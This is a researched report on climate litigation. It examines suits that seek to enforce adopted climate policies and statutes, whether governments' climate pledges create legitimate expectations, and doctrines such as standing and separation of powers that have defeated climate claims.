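- **Governments have endorsed it.** Otherwise the state can call it one expert's opinion, as Switzerland did with the Climate Action Tracker.
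- **It is tied to a threshold of harm.** The number has to show what people risk if the state falls short. Without that link, a court has no reason to treat it as a matter of rights.
- **It is divisible among those responsible.** A global total does not tell a judge what one country owes, and an appeal court in The Hague could not find a percentage for Shell alone.

The 25 to 40 percent range had the first three properties and nearly had the fourth, because it covered a group of countries that the Dutch courts could compare with the Netherlands. A global carbon budget has the first three but not the fourth.

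## Orders to carry out climate policies and laws already adopted

Judges in implementation suits don't have to divide up a global carbon budget, because any number they need comes from the government's own policy. These suits have succeeded with commitments ranging from a policy paper with no legal force to a target in a statute, though judges have to add more to turn a weaker commitment into a duty.

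### A neglected policy in Pakistan

Pakistan adopted a National Climate Change Policy in 2012 and followed it with a framework for implementing it from 2014 to 2030. The country emits little but suffers badly from floods and droughts, so the framework dealt mainly with adaptation, such as saving water. No statute made either document binding. In August 2015 Asghar Leghari, a farmer, complained to the Lahore High Court that neither had been put into practice and that he could lose his livelihood as a result.

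In *Ashgar Leghari v. Federation of Pakistan* (2015), the Lahore High Court held that the state's "delay and lethargy" in carrying out its framework for implementing climate policy violated citizens' fundamental rights. It relied mainly on the constitutional rights to life and dignity, which it read as including a healthy environment. The legal duty came from these rights, and the judge, Syed Mansoor Ali Shah, used the framework to determine what the duty required in practice. He summoned officials from about twenty ministries and departments. One from the climate ministry said that the framework contained 734 actions, 232 of them due by 2016, and admitted that most departments had responded poorly.

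Each department had to appoint a "focal person" for climate change and list the priority actions it could finish by the end of 2015. Ten days later the judge set up a Climate Change Commission of 21 members, including senior civil servants, environmental groups and Leghari's lawyer. He kept the case open and held 28 hearings in all.

When the judge dissolved the commission in January 2018, the official count was 735 actions, 242 of them priorities. The Lahore High Court's *Asghar Leghari Versus Federation of Pakistan* (2018) says that 160 of the 242 priority actions, or 66.11 percent, had been completed. But the commission's report, which the judgment reproduces, counted actions that the working groups had "addressed", and it noted that nobody had requested or submitted a completion report for any of them. Another passage of the report gives the number as 144 and says that no sector had addressed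 any further priority areas since the previous report. The two-thirds figure therefore measures reported progress, and many of the actions were things like research, training and awareness campaigns.

The judge replaced the commission with a six-member standing committee, which can ask the court to reopen the case. International IDEA's *Leghari v Federation of Pakistan (Lahore High Court, 2015)* rates the ruling as implemented and credits the commission with early drafts of a national water policy and a Punjab water law. It finds little public evidence of what the standing committee has done since. The commission got officials to work on a policy they had ignored, but it depended on their cooperation and on an unusually patient judge.

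### Colombia's deforestation pledge

Colombia's government promised to end net deforestation in its part of the Amazon by 2020, and its development plan for 2014 to 2018 included a net-zero deforestation target. But deforestation there rose by 44 percent between 2015 and 2016, according to Natural Justice's *Future Generations v. Ministry of the Environment and Others* (2020). Twenty-five people aged 7 to 25 sued with the help of the human rights group Dejusticia.

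The Supreme Court ruled for them in April 2018. According to a summary by InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, the court cited both the pledge and national law in finding the government legally obliged to reduce deforestation. ESCR-Net's *STC 4360-2018* adds that the claimants' case rested on voluntary commitments made at climate summits as well. The court linked these duties and commitments to rights such as life, health and water, and unlike the German court, it extended these rights to future generations. It also declared the Colombian Amazon a holder of rights.

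Forest loss was rising when the government had pledged to cut it to zero, so the court could see the failure without working out Colombia's fair share. The judges ordered national and local authorities to write an action plan with deadlines, revise land-use policies and draw up an "intergenerational pact for the life of the Colombian Amazon", according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, a database of rulings on nature. They did not order the government to reach zero forest loss by 2020. The Lahore judge had a ready list of actions to supervise, but the Colombian court had a target without an adequate list, so the claimants won a set of new plans.

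### Brazil's idle fund and abandoned forest plan

Brazil's Climate Fund had a firmer legal basis because a 2009 statute created it to pay for cutting emissions and adapting to warming. BIICL's *The Brazilian Supreme Court and the Climate Fund Case* explains that the federal government under President Jair Bolsonaro failed to allocate all of the fund's money for 2019 and part of 2020. Opposition parties sued in 2020 (ADPF 708), and the Supreme Federal Court ruled in their favour on 1 July 2022.

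The court held that the executive had a constitutional duty to run the fund and allocate its resources, based on the separation of powers and the right to a healthy environment, even though governments normally have some freedom over when to spend money. The separation of powers usually helps governments in climate cases, but here it counted against the president, who had in effect suspended a law that congress had passed. According to ESCR-Net's *PSB et al. v. Brazil (on Climate Fund) ADPF 708*, the court ordered the government not to neglect the fund again and barred it from withholding the money.

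The court also classed the Paris Agreement as a human rights treaty, and such treaties rank above ordinary statutes in Brazil. ESCR-Net quotes the legal scholar Maria Antonia Tigre, who concludes that judges may now strike down any law or decree that contradicts the agreement or Brazil's own contribution under it. That may go too far, because Bodansky reads the agreement as not obliging parties to achieve their contributions. On that reading, a law that makes a contribution harder to achieve does not necessarily contradict the treaty. The court did not test this point in the fund case, because the statute and the constitution were enough to decide the case.

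A second case, ADPF 760, concerned a federal action plan against Amazon deforestation that the Bolsonaro government had abandoned. The claimants wanted the government to resume the plan and meet an existing target of no more than 3,925 square kilometres of deforestation a year. In 2022 Justice Cármen Lúcia, who was in charge of the case, voted to order this. According to the Climate Litigation Database, she compared the slow dismantling of environmental agencies and rules to a "termite infestation", visible only to someone who looks at the whole structure. Another judge then asked for more time.

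By the time the court resumed, President Lula had taken office and restored the plan by decree. Advocacia-Geral da União's *Ações Ambientais* (2023) records that the government's lawyers asked the judges to take this into account. In 2024 the court upheld the suit in part, without declaring that the unconstitutional situation was continuing. Instituto Socioambiental's *For STF, Bolsonaro government promoted massive violation of rights*, from a group that helped draft the suit, reports that the judges unanimously found that rights had been violated under Bolsonaro. The court ordered the government to carry out the plan, reach the old target by 2027 and end illegal deforestation by 2030. This made Lula's political promise part of a court order, though his government had little reason to resist it.

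### France: a target nine years away

France's energy code sets a target of cutting emissions by 40 percent between 1990 and 2030. Its environment code requires the government to set a series of emissions caps by decree, called carbon budgets, most of which cover five years. An EU regulation also required France to cut emissions from sectors such as transport and buildings by 37 percent from 2005 levels. In November 2018 the coastal town of Grande-Synthe asked the government to take further measures, and sued after getting no reply.

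In *Decision n° 427301* (2020), the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted the town's standing because the town faced growing risks of flooding and drought. It denied standing to the mayor, who argued that his own home might flood by 2040. The court said it could not make ministers send bills to parliament. It also held that individuals cannot rely on the Paris Agreement directly, but that courts must take it into account when interpreting the French statutes that implement it.

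The government had missed its first cap, for 2015 to 2018, cutting emissions by about 1 percent a year instead of 2.2 percent. The Conseil d'État gave it three months to show how it could still reach the 2030 target without new measures, which it could not do. The minister said that existing measures and a climate bill then before parliament would together cut emissions by about 38 percent by 2030. In *Commune de Grande-Synthe et autre* (2021), the court took this as an admission that existing measures alone would fall short. It ordered the prime minister to take "all useful measures" by 31 March 2022 but left the choice of measures open. The court closed the case in 2025, after emissions had fallen faster.

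### Ireland: a plan that didn't say how

Ireland's 2015 statute committed the country to a "low carbon, climate resilient and environmentally sustainable economy" by the end of 2050, but set no percentage target. It required the government to adopt a plan at least every five years. Under section 4, each plan had to "specify the manner in which it is proposed to achieve" that objective, including the measures for each sector.

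The government's 2017 plan said it was neither prudent nor possible to set out detailed measures up to 2050. For agriculture, it proposed more research, for example into cattle genetics and farmers' reluctance to join environmental schemes. In 2018, the statutory advisory council reported that emissions were rising by 2 million tonnes a year, although national policy required carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 1 million tonnes a year.

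In *Friends of the Irish Environment CLG v. The Government of Ireland* (2020), the Supreme Court of Ireland quashed the government's climate plan. It held that the statute required a plan covering all 33 years to 2050, though in less detail for later years, and that a "reasonable and interested" member of the public must be able to tell how the government meant to reach the objective (paragraphs 6.20 and 6.38). Too much of the plan depended on further study. A more detailed plan from 2019 could not make up for this because it had not gone through the public consultation the statute required.

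The government argued that the plan was only policy and that judges could review the procedure but not its contents. The court replied that "what might once have been policy has become law" (paragraph 9.1). If ministers had simply announced the same objective and then published a vague plan, the court might have had to ask whether it could review the plan at all (paragraph 6.24). Under the statute, judges could check whether the plan set out what the government intended to do, but they could not choose between measures such as smaller herds and more electric cars.

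The ruling was narrower than the campaigners had hoped. The court did not decide whether the plan could lawfully allow emissions to rise in its early years, which was their central complaint.

### England: what the minister knew

The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 requires net zero emissions by 2050 and a series of five-year caps on the way, called carbon budgets. Section 13 obliges the responsible minister to prepare policies that the minister "considers will enable" the country to stay within the caps, and section 14 requires the minister to report on those policies to parliament. The wording leaves the judgement to the minister, but a court can still examine whether the minister had enough information to make it.

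In July 2022 the High Court in London found that the government's 2021 Net Zero Strategy did not comply with the Act. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95 percent of the cuts needed for the sixth cap, which covers 2033 to 2037. But the minister's briefing did not show how much each policy would contribute or how the government would make up the remaining 5 percent. The judge held that without this information the minister could not properly decide whether the policies would be enough, and parliament could not assess the strategy. The Act did not require the quantified policies to deliver all the cuts, provided the minister had a sound basis for expecting other measures to close the gap.

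The government published a new plan in March 2023 with figures for individual policies, and the same three campaign groups, Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project, sued again. In May 2024 another High Court judge ruled that this plan was also unlawful, so the government had to write a third. The minister had assumed that the government would deliver every policy in full, but the briefing did not support that assumption or show clearly which policies were at risk of falling short. The minister had also misapplied a separate requirement in section 13 that the policies must contribute to sustainable development, by asking only whether they were likely to.

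Neither judge found that the UK would miss its caps. A minister could probably satisfy section 13 with much the same policies after receiving frank advice about the risks and still reasonably thinking the policies sufficient.

### Are these suits easier to win?

The best evidence for this comes from cases in which claimants made both kinds of argument before the same judges. In Ireland, the campaigners won on the statute but lost their claims about the rights to life and bodily integrity, because their organisation was a company and had neither right. In the 2022 English case, the judge accepted the statutory arguments about the minister's briefing and the report to parliament but rejected an argument based on human rights. Grande-Synthe could use the French target but could not rely directly on the Paris Agreement. IDDRI, a French policy institute, thinks the decision in that case was less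 innovative than the French laws that had turned the Paris goals into a national emissions path with caps for each period.

In *Neubauer*, however, a forecast shortfall against the 2030 target did not help the complainants, because the German judges were applying a constitutional minimum. The French court ordered further measures over a similar shortfall because it was asking whether the government was following a statute. Arguing that a government has failed to implement its commitments is therefore not enough to make a case easy.

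In Pakistan and Colombia, the judges had to use constitutional rights to give a policy or pledge legal force, a step at least as bold as many ambition suits require. The European statutory cases are easier mainly because they rest on legislation.

Even with a statute, a suit about a future target can turn into an argument over forecasts. France's Conseil d'État avoided this in 2021 because of the minister's admission, but in *Municipality of Grande-Synthe and others* (2025) it had to weigh past emissions, new measures, possible policy reversals and expert projections to decide whether the 2030 target was "reasonably attainable". It sensibly accepted a projected cut of 39.5 percent as close to 40, because it expected newer measures to increase the cut.

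Claimants in implementation suits also tend to win less, because these suits cannot normally produce a target stricter than the one already in force. The Dutch order in *Urgenda* set a limit that was not in the government's own policy, while the Irish and English rulings required better plans. In 2025 the French court excluded a stricter EU target adopted after its first order, because it was enforcing the targets as they stood in July 2021.

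### When the government changes the policy

A government facing such a suit can weaken the commitment instead of meeting it. The French government partly did so. In April 2020, while Grande-Synthe's case was pending, it issued a decree that raised the cap for 2019 to 2023:

| Period | Cap set in 2015 (million tonnes a year) | Cap after the 2020 decree |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | 442 | 442 |
| 2019–2023 | 399 | 422 |
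| 2024–2028 | 358 | 359 |
| 2029–2033 | None yet | 300 |

The court refused to consider the town's argument that the higher cap was unlawful, because the town was challenging the government's refusal to act, and that refusal did not depend on the decree. France then emitted an average of 406 million tonnes a year from 2019 to 2023, more than the cap set in 2015 allowed. In 2025 the court treated this as comfortable compliance with the second cap, which a technical adjustment had by then raised to 425 million.

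The government lost despite the decree because the 40 percent target was set by statute and the 37 percent target by EU law, and ministers could change neither by decree. The court also saw the looser early caps as a reason to demand new measures, because they meant steeper cuts later.

A statute offers less protection against a new parliamentary majority. In the UK, ministers who want to loosen a cap must get advice from the independent Climate Change Committee and then parliament's approval, but parliament can repeal the whole Act. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party returned to power. Repeal would remove sections 13 and 14, on which campaigners won both cases. They would then have to rely on human rights law, on which the claimants in 2022 failed.

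Courts can make it harder for a government to abandon a climate policy by tying the policy to law that ministers or a simple majority cannot remove. Brazil's ranking of the Paris Agreement above ordinary statutes might have this effect, and so might Germany's requirement that parliament justify a weaker climate goal under the constitution. If Pakistan's government withdrew its climate framework, the right to life would still apply, but judges would no longer have an official list of 242 priority actions to enforce.

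## Legitimate expectations: whether a government's policy promise binds it

Campaigners might argue that a government cannot withdraw a climate policy because it promised to keep it. The doctrine of legitimate expectation, found in English law and the legal systems descended from it, sometimes supports this argument. Under it, a court may hold a public body to a clear promise or, as the barrister Jonathan Moffett explains in *Resiling From Legitimate Expectations*, to a past practice that implies one.

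The doctrine takes two forms. A procedural expectation gives people the right to be consulted or heard before a public body changes its policy, but the body may still go ahead with the change. A substantive expectation is a claim to the promised outcome. A procedural expectation about a climate target would require ministers to consult before dropping it, while a substantive one would require them to meet it.

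### Unions, patients and islanders

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had let its staff join national trade unions since 1947 and had a settled practice of consulting the unions about important changes to working conditions. In January 1984 the government announced without warning that staff could no longer belong to these unions. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard the unions' challenge (*In re the Council of Civil Service Unions and others*, 1984) and accepted that such a practice can create a legitimate expectation, just as an express promise can. The unions still lost because the judges found that national security outweighed the expectation. Strikes and other protests had disrupted GCHQ seven times between 1979 and 1981, and the judges accepted evidence that consulting the unions might have provoked more.

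*Coughlan* is the leading case on promised outcomes. Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, and seven other patients moved to Mardon House after the health authority promised it would be their "home for life". The authority later decided to close it. According to the Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan*, the Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise was an abuse of power, because the authority had shown no overriding public interest and had not offered the patients an equivalent home.

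The *Coughlan* judges described three kinds of case, which the UK Supreme Court quoted in its 2019 *Finucane* judgment (paragraph 56):

- The authority need only bear its earlier policy in mind, and a court will intervene only if the new decision is irrational.
- The authority has promised to consult, and must do so unless it has an overriding reason, which the court assesses for itself.
- The authority has promised a substantive benefit, and the court weighs the unfairness of breaking the promise against the public interest in doing so.

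A claimant who wants the promised outcome needs to be in the third group, but most national policies belong in the first.

The promise must also be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". The claimants failed that test in the second *Bancoult* case in 2008. Britain had removed the people of the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, to make way for an American military base. In 2000, after losing in court, the government announced that the islanders could return to some of the islands, while it continued to study whether resettlement was feasible. In 2004 it banned them again. The House of Lords ruled for the government by three votes to two. The Law Gazette's *Abuse of power* reports the majority's view that the government had not clearly promised the islanders a right to return even if they could not resettle there. Lord Bingham, dissenting, thought the announcement had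 assured them of that right.

### A promise to the whole electorate

In 2004 Tony Blair's government promised a referendum on a treaty that would give the EU a constitution. French and Dutch voters rejected the treaty, and in 2007 EU governments signed the Lisbon Treaty, which contained many of the same reforms. When the British government refused to hold a referendum on it, the businessman Stuart Wheeler sued, arguing that the promise covered any treaty with equivalent effect.

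In *Wheeler, R (on the application of) v Office of the Prime Minister* (2008), the High Court of Justice found that ministers had promised a referendum on the EU's Constitutional Treaty only, and not on the Lisbon Treaty that replaced it. One academic had counted 35 substantive differences between the two treaties, and the judges said they had no legal standard for deciding whether these differences mattered enough to put the Lisbon Treaty outside the promise (paragraphs 33 and 34). A claimant relying on a numerical emissions target could avoid this problem, because a judge can tell whether a country has cut emissions by 50 percent.

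The rest of the judgment would be a much bigger obstacle. Even an express promise of a vote on the Lisbon Treaty would have been unenforceable, because it lay "so deep in the macro-political field" that courts should stay out (paragraph 43). The judges compared it to a promise to call an early general election, for which a government answers to parliament and the voters. A referendum also required legislation, so the court would have had to order ministers to introduce a bill. That would have interfered with parliament, and ministers could then have voted against the bill (paragraphs 48 and 49).

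Much the same reasoning applies to most promises to the whole public. In *Coughlan*, eight patients had received the promise, and the court could foresee what enforcing it would involve. A change in energy policy affects millions of people, most of whom are not represented in court. Judges also worry about freezing policy, since an election would achieve little if each government were legally bound by its predecessor's promises. In *Nadarajah* (2005), Lord Justice Laws said that a promise is harder to break lawfully if it is unambiguous, the government made it to a specific group and people relied on it to their detriment. Most national climate pledges meet at most the first of these conditions.

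But a large audience does not defeat every claim. The court in *Wheeler* treated it as relevant but not decisive (paragraph 44), and in 2007 Greenpeace won a case about a promise made to the whole country. The government had promised in a white paper to hold "the fullest public consultation" before any decision to build new nuclear power stations. The High Court held that the government's consultation was seriously flawed and broke this promise. Greenpeace had asked only for a proper consultation. The government held a second consultation and approved new nuclear power stations in 2008.

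*Finucane* shows that a court may not enforce even a clear, specific promise. After the 1989 murder of the Belfast solicitor Patrick Finucane, the government promised a public inquiry, but a later government ordered a more limited review instead. The UK Supreme Court agreed that the promise was unequivocal and thought that Finucane's widow did not need to show that she had relied on it to her detriment. But it held that such a promise is difficult to enforce if ministers abandon it in good faith and on genuine policy grounds (paragraph 76). She won her appeal on a different ground, that the state had still not investigated the killing as Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, on the right to life, requires (Glasson 2019, *In the matter of an application by Geraldine Finucane for Judicial Review*). The successful European climate claimants have likewise relied on a right instead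 of on a promise alone.

### Heathrow and the words "Government policy"

Campaigners against a third runway at London's Heathrow airport tried to use ministers' statements differently, as evidence of government policy. In June 2018 the transport secretary adopted a national policy statement in favour of the runway. Section 5(8) of the Planning Act 2008 required the document to explain how it took account of "Government policy" on climate change. Friends of the Earth and another group, Plan B Earth, argued that this policy included the government's commitment to the Paris Agreement. Britain had ratified the agreement, and in March 2016 the ministers Andrea Leadsom and Amber Rudd had said that the country would write the Paris goal of net zero emissions into law. In February 2020 the Court of Appeal agreed with the campaigners and declared that the policy statement had no legal effect.

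The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in December, in *R (on the application of Friends of the Earth Ltd and others)* (2020). The judges read "Government policy" to mean essentially formal written statements of established policy. Otherwise, they said, civil servants would have to trawl through parliamentary debates and press statements for anything that might count (paragraph 105). At a minimum, a statement had to meet the test for legitimate expectations by being clear, unambiguous and free of relevant qualification (paragraph 106). The two ministers had not mentioned the Paris temperature limits and had left open how net zero would become law. Leadsom had stressed that there were important questions to answer first.

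The campaigners had by then conceded that ratification alone did not create government policy. The court agreed, because Britain is one of the countries where a treaty has no domestic force until parliament legislates (paragraph 108).

The court was interpreting two words in a planning statute. It was not asked whether ministers had created a legitimate expectation, although its reasoning suggests that such a claim would have failed. It also did not decide whether a third runway was compatible with Britain's climate targets. Both sides accepted that the airport would still need consent to build, and that ministers would then have to judge the project against the targets in force at that time (paragraph 98). The ruling is therefore weak evidence that courts will tolerate high-carbon projects, but better evidence of how British judges will treat ministers' remarks about a policy still taking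 shape, whether on aviation or on frontier AI.

### Teoh: an expectation from a treaty

Australia's highest court, the High Court, once gave ratification more weight, in *Minister of State for Immigration & Ethnic Affairs vs Ah Hin Teoh* (1995). Teoh, a Malaysian citizen with a young family in Australia, faced deportation because of serious criminal convictions. Australia had ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child but had not made it part of domestic law. The leading judgment called ratification a "positive statement" to the world and to the Australian people that officials would follow the convention, and held that it could create a legitimate expectation even in someone who had never heard of the treaty (paragraph 34).

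The expectation in Teoh was only procedural. Officials could still decide against the children's interests, but they first had to warn the family and let it argue its case (paragraphs 36 and 37). The judges thought a right to the outcome would bring the treaty into Australian law "by the back door".

The government moved quickly to reverse even this ruling, as Roberts describes in *Minister of State for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs v Ah Hin Teoh*. Its bills never passed at the federal level, but the High Court itself retreated from *Teoh*. In 2003 several of its judges doubted the reasoning in the case, and in 2015 three judges said that referring to legitimate expectations was unhelpful and that courts should just ask what a fair procedure required. The Parliament of Australia's *Administrative decisions (effect of international instruments)*, a Senate committee report on one of the bills,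 quotes an earlier judge's warning that the word "legitimate" wrongly suggests a right to the thing expected. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Refashioning legitimate expectations* (2015), Australian officials owe people only a fair procedure before acting against their expectations.

Officials can hold a fair hearing in a deportation case because they know whom they must hear. But weakening a national emissions target affects everyone in the country, so a right to be heard amounts to little more than a public consultation.

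### People who spent money because of a rule

German and EU courts apply a similar principle, which German lawyers call *Vertrauensschutz*, or protection of trust. The typical claimant has spent money or given something up because of a rule. In 1988, for example, the EU's Court of Justice ruled for a Dutch farmer named Mulder. He had accepted an EU payment to stop selling milk for five years, and new rules then denied him a quota because he had not been producing milk.

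Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied the principle to energy policy in December 2016. Parliament had allowed nuclear power stations to run for longer in 2010, but reversed this the next year, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. The court largely upheld the reversal, so the 2010 policy did not oblige parliament to keep the power stations open. But the court said operators must be able to recover money they had invested because of the extension and then lost. The EU court gave solar investors less protection in 2021, when it indicated that Italy could reduce subsidies for existing plants if a prudent operator could have foreseen the change.

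This principle does little for people who fear heatwaves, because they have rarely invested anything in reliance on an emissions target. A wind-farm developer may have, but the owner of a coal-fired power station may also have invested in reliance on a lenient rule.

### Four uses of a pledge

The winning climate claimants mostly avoided these difficulties by using pledges for other purposes. A pledge can enter a legal argument in four ways:

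- **As a promise.** The government must do what it said because it said so. The pledge itself creates the duty.
- **As evidence of knowledge.** The pledge shows that the government knew of the danger.
- **As an admission of what is necessary.** The pledge shows how large a cut the government itself thought was needed.
- **As content for an open-ended duty.** A constitution may say only that the state must protect life or nature, and judges use the pledge to work out what that means in practice.

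The main rulings against governments fall mostly into the last three groups, or rest on a statute:

| Ruling | Main use of the government's commitment | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| *Urgenda* | Admission: the abandoned 30 percent target | European Convention |
| *Neubauer* | Content: the Paris goal named in the climate statute | German constitution |
| *Leghari* | Content: the list of actions in the climate framework | Constitutional rights |
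| *KlimaSeniorinnen* | Knowledge and content: states' acceptance of the danger and of carbon neutrality | European Convention |
| *Klimaatzaak* | Content: the EU's 55 percent target | European Convention and Belgian negligence law |
| Colombian Amazon case | Content, and perhaps promise: the zero-deforestation pledge | Constitutional rights and national law |
| *Grande-Synthe*, *Friends of the Irish Environment* and the English net zero cases | The commitment was already law | Statute |

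Only the Colombian ruling comes close to enforcing a pledge as a promise. The European Court relied on Norway's assurance in the oil licence case, but in the government's favour.

The other three uses are easier for claimants because a statement does not have to pass the *Bancoult* test to count as evidence. The remarks by Leadsom and Rudd were too qualified to be "Government policy", but a claimant could still have cited them to show that ministers knew in 2016 that emissions would have to reach net zero. It also doesn't matter how many people the government was addressing or whether anyone relied on what it said.

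Evidence also survives a change of policy better than a promise does. A new government can often withdraw a promise by giving a genuine policy reason, but it cannot change what its predecessor knew or said was necessary. It can argue that the science has changed, although the Dutch state had no scientific reason to offer for dropping its 30 percent target. Content is less secure than evidence because a government can replace one policy with another. *Neubauer* makes this harder in Germany.

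But none of these three uses creates a duty. Claimants without a constitutional right, treaty right or statute to support them must rely on the promise itself, and in England or Australia that will probably win them a consultation at most.

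## Legal doctrines that have defeated climate suits

Many climate suits end before a judge considers whether the government has done enough, in which case a constitutional or treaty right is of little use to the claimants. Courts have rules about who may sue, what a judge can order and which decisions belong to politicians. A suit over a whole country's emissions tends to run into several of these rules at once.

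### How often courts avoid the climate treaties

Nollkaemper (2025), in *Avoid, Align or Contest?*, examined 148 cases in which claimants had relied on the UNFCCC, the Kyoto Protocol, the Paris Agreement or decisions of the annual climate conferences. He found most of them by searching the Sabin Center's databases for the names of the treaties and checking the results by hand. Courts had ruled in 109 of the cases, and he sorted the rulings by how judges had responded to the treaty argument:

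- **Avoidance (58 cases):** The court did not rule on the argument.
- **Alignment (over 40):** The court interpreted domestic law in the light of the treaties, or cited them in support of its decision.
- **Contestation (very few):** The court weighed climate commitments against other protected interests, such as property or the right of Indigenous people to be consulted.

In ten more cases, the court relied only on domestic law. Judges who explained why they had avoided the treaties most often said that the matter was for politicians (about 14 cases) or that the claimants lacked standing (about 12). In 13 cases, judges gave no real explanation.

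Nollkaemper expected standing to be a bigger obstacle than it proved to be, because the climate treaties give individuals no rights. He thinks claimants got round it largely by combining the treaties with domestic law and human rights, which featured in about 88 of the 148 cases.

These figures do not show how often claimants win. A court can ignore the Paris Agreement and still rule against the government under a statute. Alignment can also favour the government, as when a South African court read the country's climate commitments as allowing new coal-fired power stations. Nollkaemper concedes that in some of his avoidance cases, the court in fact ruled that the government had not breached the treaties. Most of the cases come from Europe and Latin America, none come from China or Saudi Arabia, and he left out suits that never mentioned a climate treaty.

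### Standing when everyone is affected

The EU's courts have one of the strictest standing rules. A private person who wants them to annul a general law must show "individual concern". The EU's Court of Justice held in *Plaumann* (1963) that this means the measure must affect the person because of something that sets them apart from everyone else. The German clementine importer who brought that case lost because anyone could enter the trade.

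In *Carvalho*, filed in 2018, a Swedish association of young Indigenous Sámi and families working in farming or tourism in five EU countries, Kenya and Fiji challenged the EU's climate laws. According to *CJEU upholds the inadmissibility of the appeal against the climate package*, they wanted the EU to raise its 2030 target for cutting emissions from 40 percent to at least 50 to 60 percent. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in 2019. It accepted that climate change may affect one person differently from another but held that this did not give anyone standing to challenge a general law. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed the dismissal in *Judgment in Case C-565/19 P* (2021).

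The rule has the odd effect that the more people a law harms, the harder it is for any of them to challenge it. By contrast, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in *Neubauer* let individuals complain about the loss of their own future freedom even though the statute affected practically everyone in Germany. An administrative court in Kyiv went further and held that anyone could sue over Ukraine's failure to meet its climate commitments, since meeting them was in the public interest.

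*Carvalho* therefore has little bearing on climate suits outside the EU's own courts. *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation* asks whether the *Plaumann* test can survive *KlimaSeniorinnen*, in which the European Court of Human Rights allowed associations to bring climate claims. That ruling does not bind the EU's courts, because the EU has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights.

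Sweden is bound by the Convention, so its Supreme Court had to apply the new standing rule in February 2025 in *Aurora*, a class action by about 300 young people, including Greta Thunberg. They argued that Sweden had never worked out its fair share of global emissions and sought extra cuts of 6.4 to 9.4 million tonnes a year, about a third of them in Sweden.

The Swedish Supreme Court's *The action regarding climate change brought against the state is inadmissible* explains that the claimants had not shown that they were at particularly serious risk or urgently needed individual protection, and that one person suing on behalf of 300 others did not count as an association. The court added that no Swedish court could order parliament or the government to take specific climate measures, or declare that the state had violated the European Convention on Human Rights by failing to take the measures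 the claimants listed. It left open whether an association could seek a simple declaration that the state had violated people's rights.

The young people acted on this in February 2026, when they sued again as an association and asked only for such a declaration. *Unika klimatmålet mot staten når nu tingsrätten* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the state no longer objects to a court hearing the case, though it denies having violated anyone's rights. The two sides met in Stockholm District Court in September to prepare for a trial, which has no date yet. An appeal court ordered Aurora to pay the state's legal costs from the first case, but the group has challenged that decision.

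The claimants could therefore fix their standing problem by changing who sued, but they had to settle for a weaker remedy. Linnéa Nordlander points out in *Sweden’s first systemic climate mitigation case and the application of KlimaSeniorinnen* (Columbia Law School, 2025) that even if they win, the state will have no formal duty to act.

### When a judge cannot provide a remedy

In US federal courts, a claimant must show that they have an injury, that the defendant caused it and that a court order would probably relieve it. American lawyers treat all three requirements as part of standing, but the last is about the judge's power to help.

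The doctrine of standing, which requires an injury that a court can remedy, defeated the 21 young people who sued in *Juliana v. United States* in 2015. They claimed a constitutional right to a climate capable of sustaining human life and wanted the government to draw up a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. In January 2020, a federal appeals court accepted that some of them had been injured and that federal policy had arguably contributed. But two of the three judges held that no court could design, supervise or enforce such a plan. They reasoned that even if the claimants wrote the plan themselves, a judge would have to decide for decades whether the government's response was good enough.

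The third judge, Josephine Staton, thought the majority was asking too much of a remedy. She pointed out that federal judges had supervised school desegregation for years, and argued that an order that perceptibly slowed warming would be worth having even if it did not stop it. The majority's concern was still reasonable, since the Lahore judge in *Leghari* held 28 hearings to supervise a plan that the government had already written.

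The *Juliana* claimants then asked for little more than a declaration that federal policy was unconstitutional. In May 2024, the appeals court ordered the trial judge to dismiss this narrower suit too, and in March 2025 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Two months later, 22 young people filed *Lighthiser v. Trump* in Montana. They tried to avoid the problem by challenging three executive orders instead of energy policy as a whole. In those orders, President Trump had promoted fossil fuels and declared an energy emergency. In October 2025 Judge Dana Christensen found overwhelming evidence that climate change was harming the claimants and that the orders would make it worse. He still dismissed the case, reluctantly, because he considered himself bound by *Juliana*. To enforce an injunction, he would have had to examine every climate-related decision federal agencies had made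 under the orders, and the claimants were in effect asking him to restore the previous administration's policy. The claimants appealed.

Eva Lighthiser, who gave the case its name, had already won a climate suit in the same state. In *Held v. Montana*, she and 15 other young people challenged a state law that barred agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions in environmental reviews. Montana's constitution guarantees a clean and healthful environment, and in December 2024 the state's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that struck the law down. Once the law was gone, agencies could consider emissions again, so the judges did not have to supervise anything. But the victory was much smaller, because the ruling did not require Montana to cut its emissions.

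### Choices that belong to politicians

Under the separation of powers, legislatures make law, governments carry it out and courts decide disputes about it. A judge may therefore refuse a case because the decision at issue is political, even if the claimants have standing and have asked for a workable order.

More than 200 Italian citizens and associations lost on this ground in February 2024. In *Giudizio Universale* ("the last judgment"), they had asked the Civil Tribunal of Rome to order the state to cut emissions by 92 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. The tribunal ruled that it had no jurisdiction. It described the complaint, in a passage Nollkaemper quotes, as aimed at "the political choices made by the holders of State sovereignty". An ordinary court could not tell parliament whether to legislate or what a law should contain. The tribunal also said that challenges to the government's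 national energy and climate plan belonged in the administrative courts, so the suit failed partly because of how Italy divides work among its courts.

Spain's Supreme Court, by contrast, did examine a national plan, and the claimants still lost. The plan aimed to cut emissions by 23 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, and Greenpeace and other groups wanted at least 55 percent. In July 2023, the court held that the plan was consistent with what Spain had to do under EU law. A court could not impose a much deeper cut, because the government had to weigh the heavy costs to the economy. (The government itself raised the target to 32 percent the following year.)

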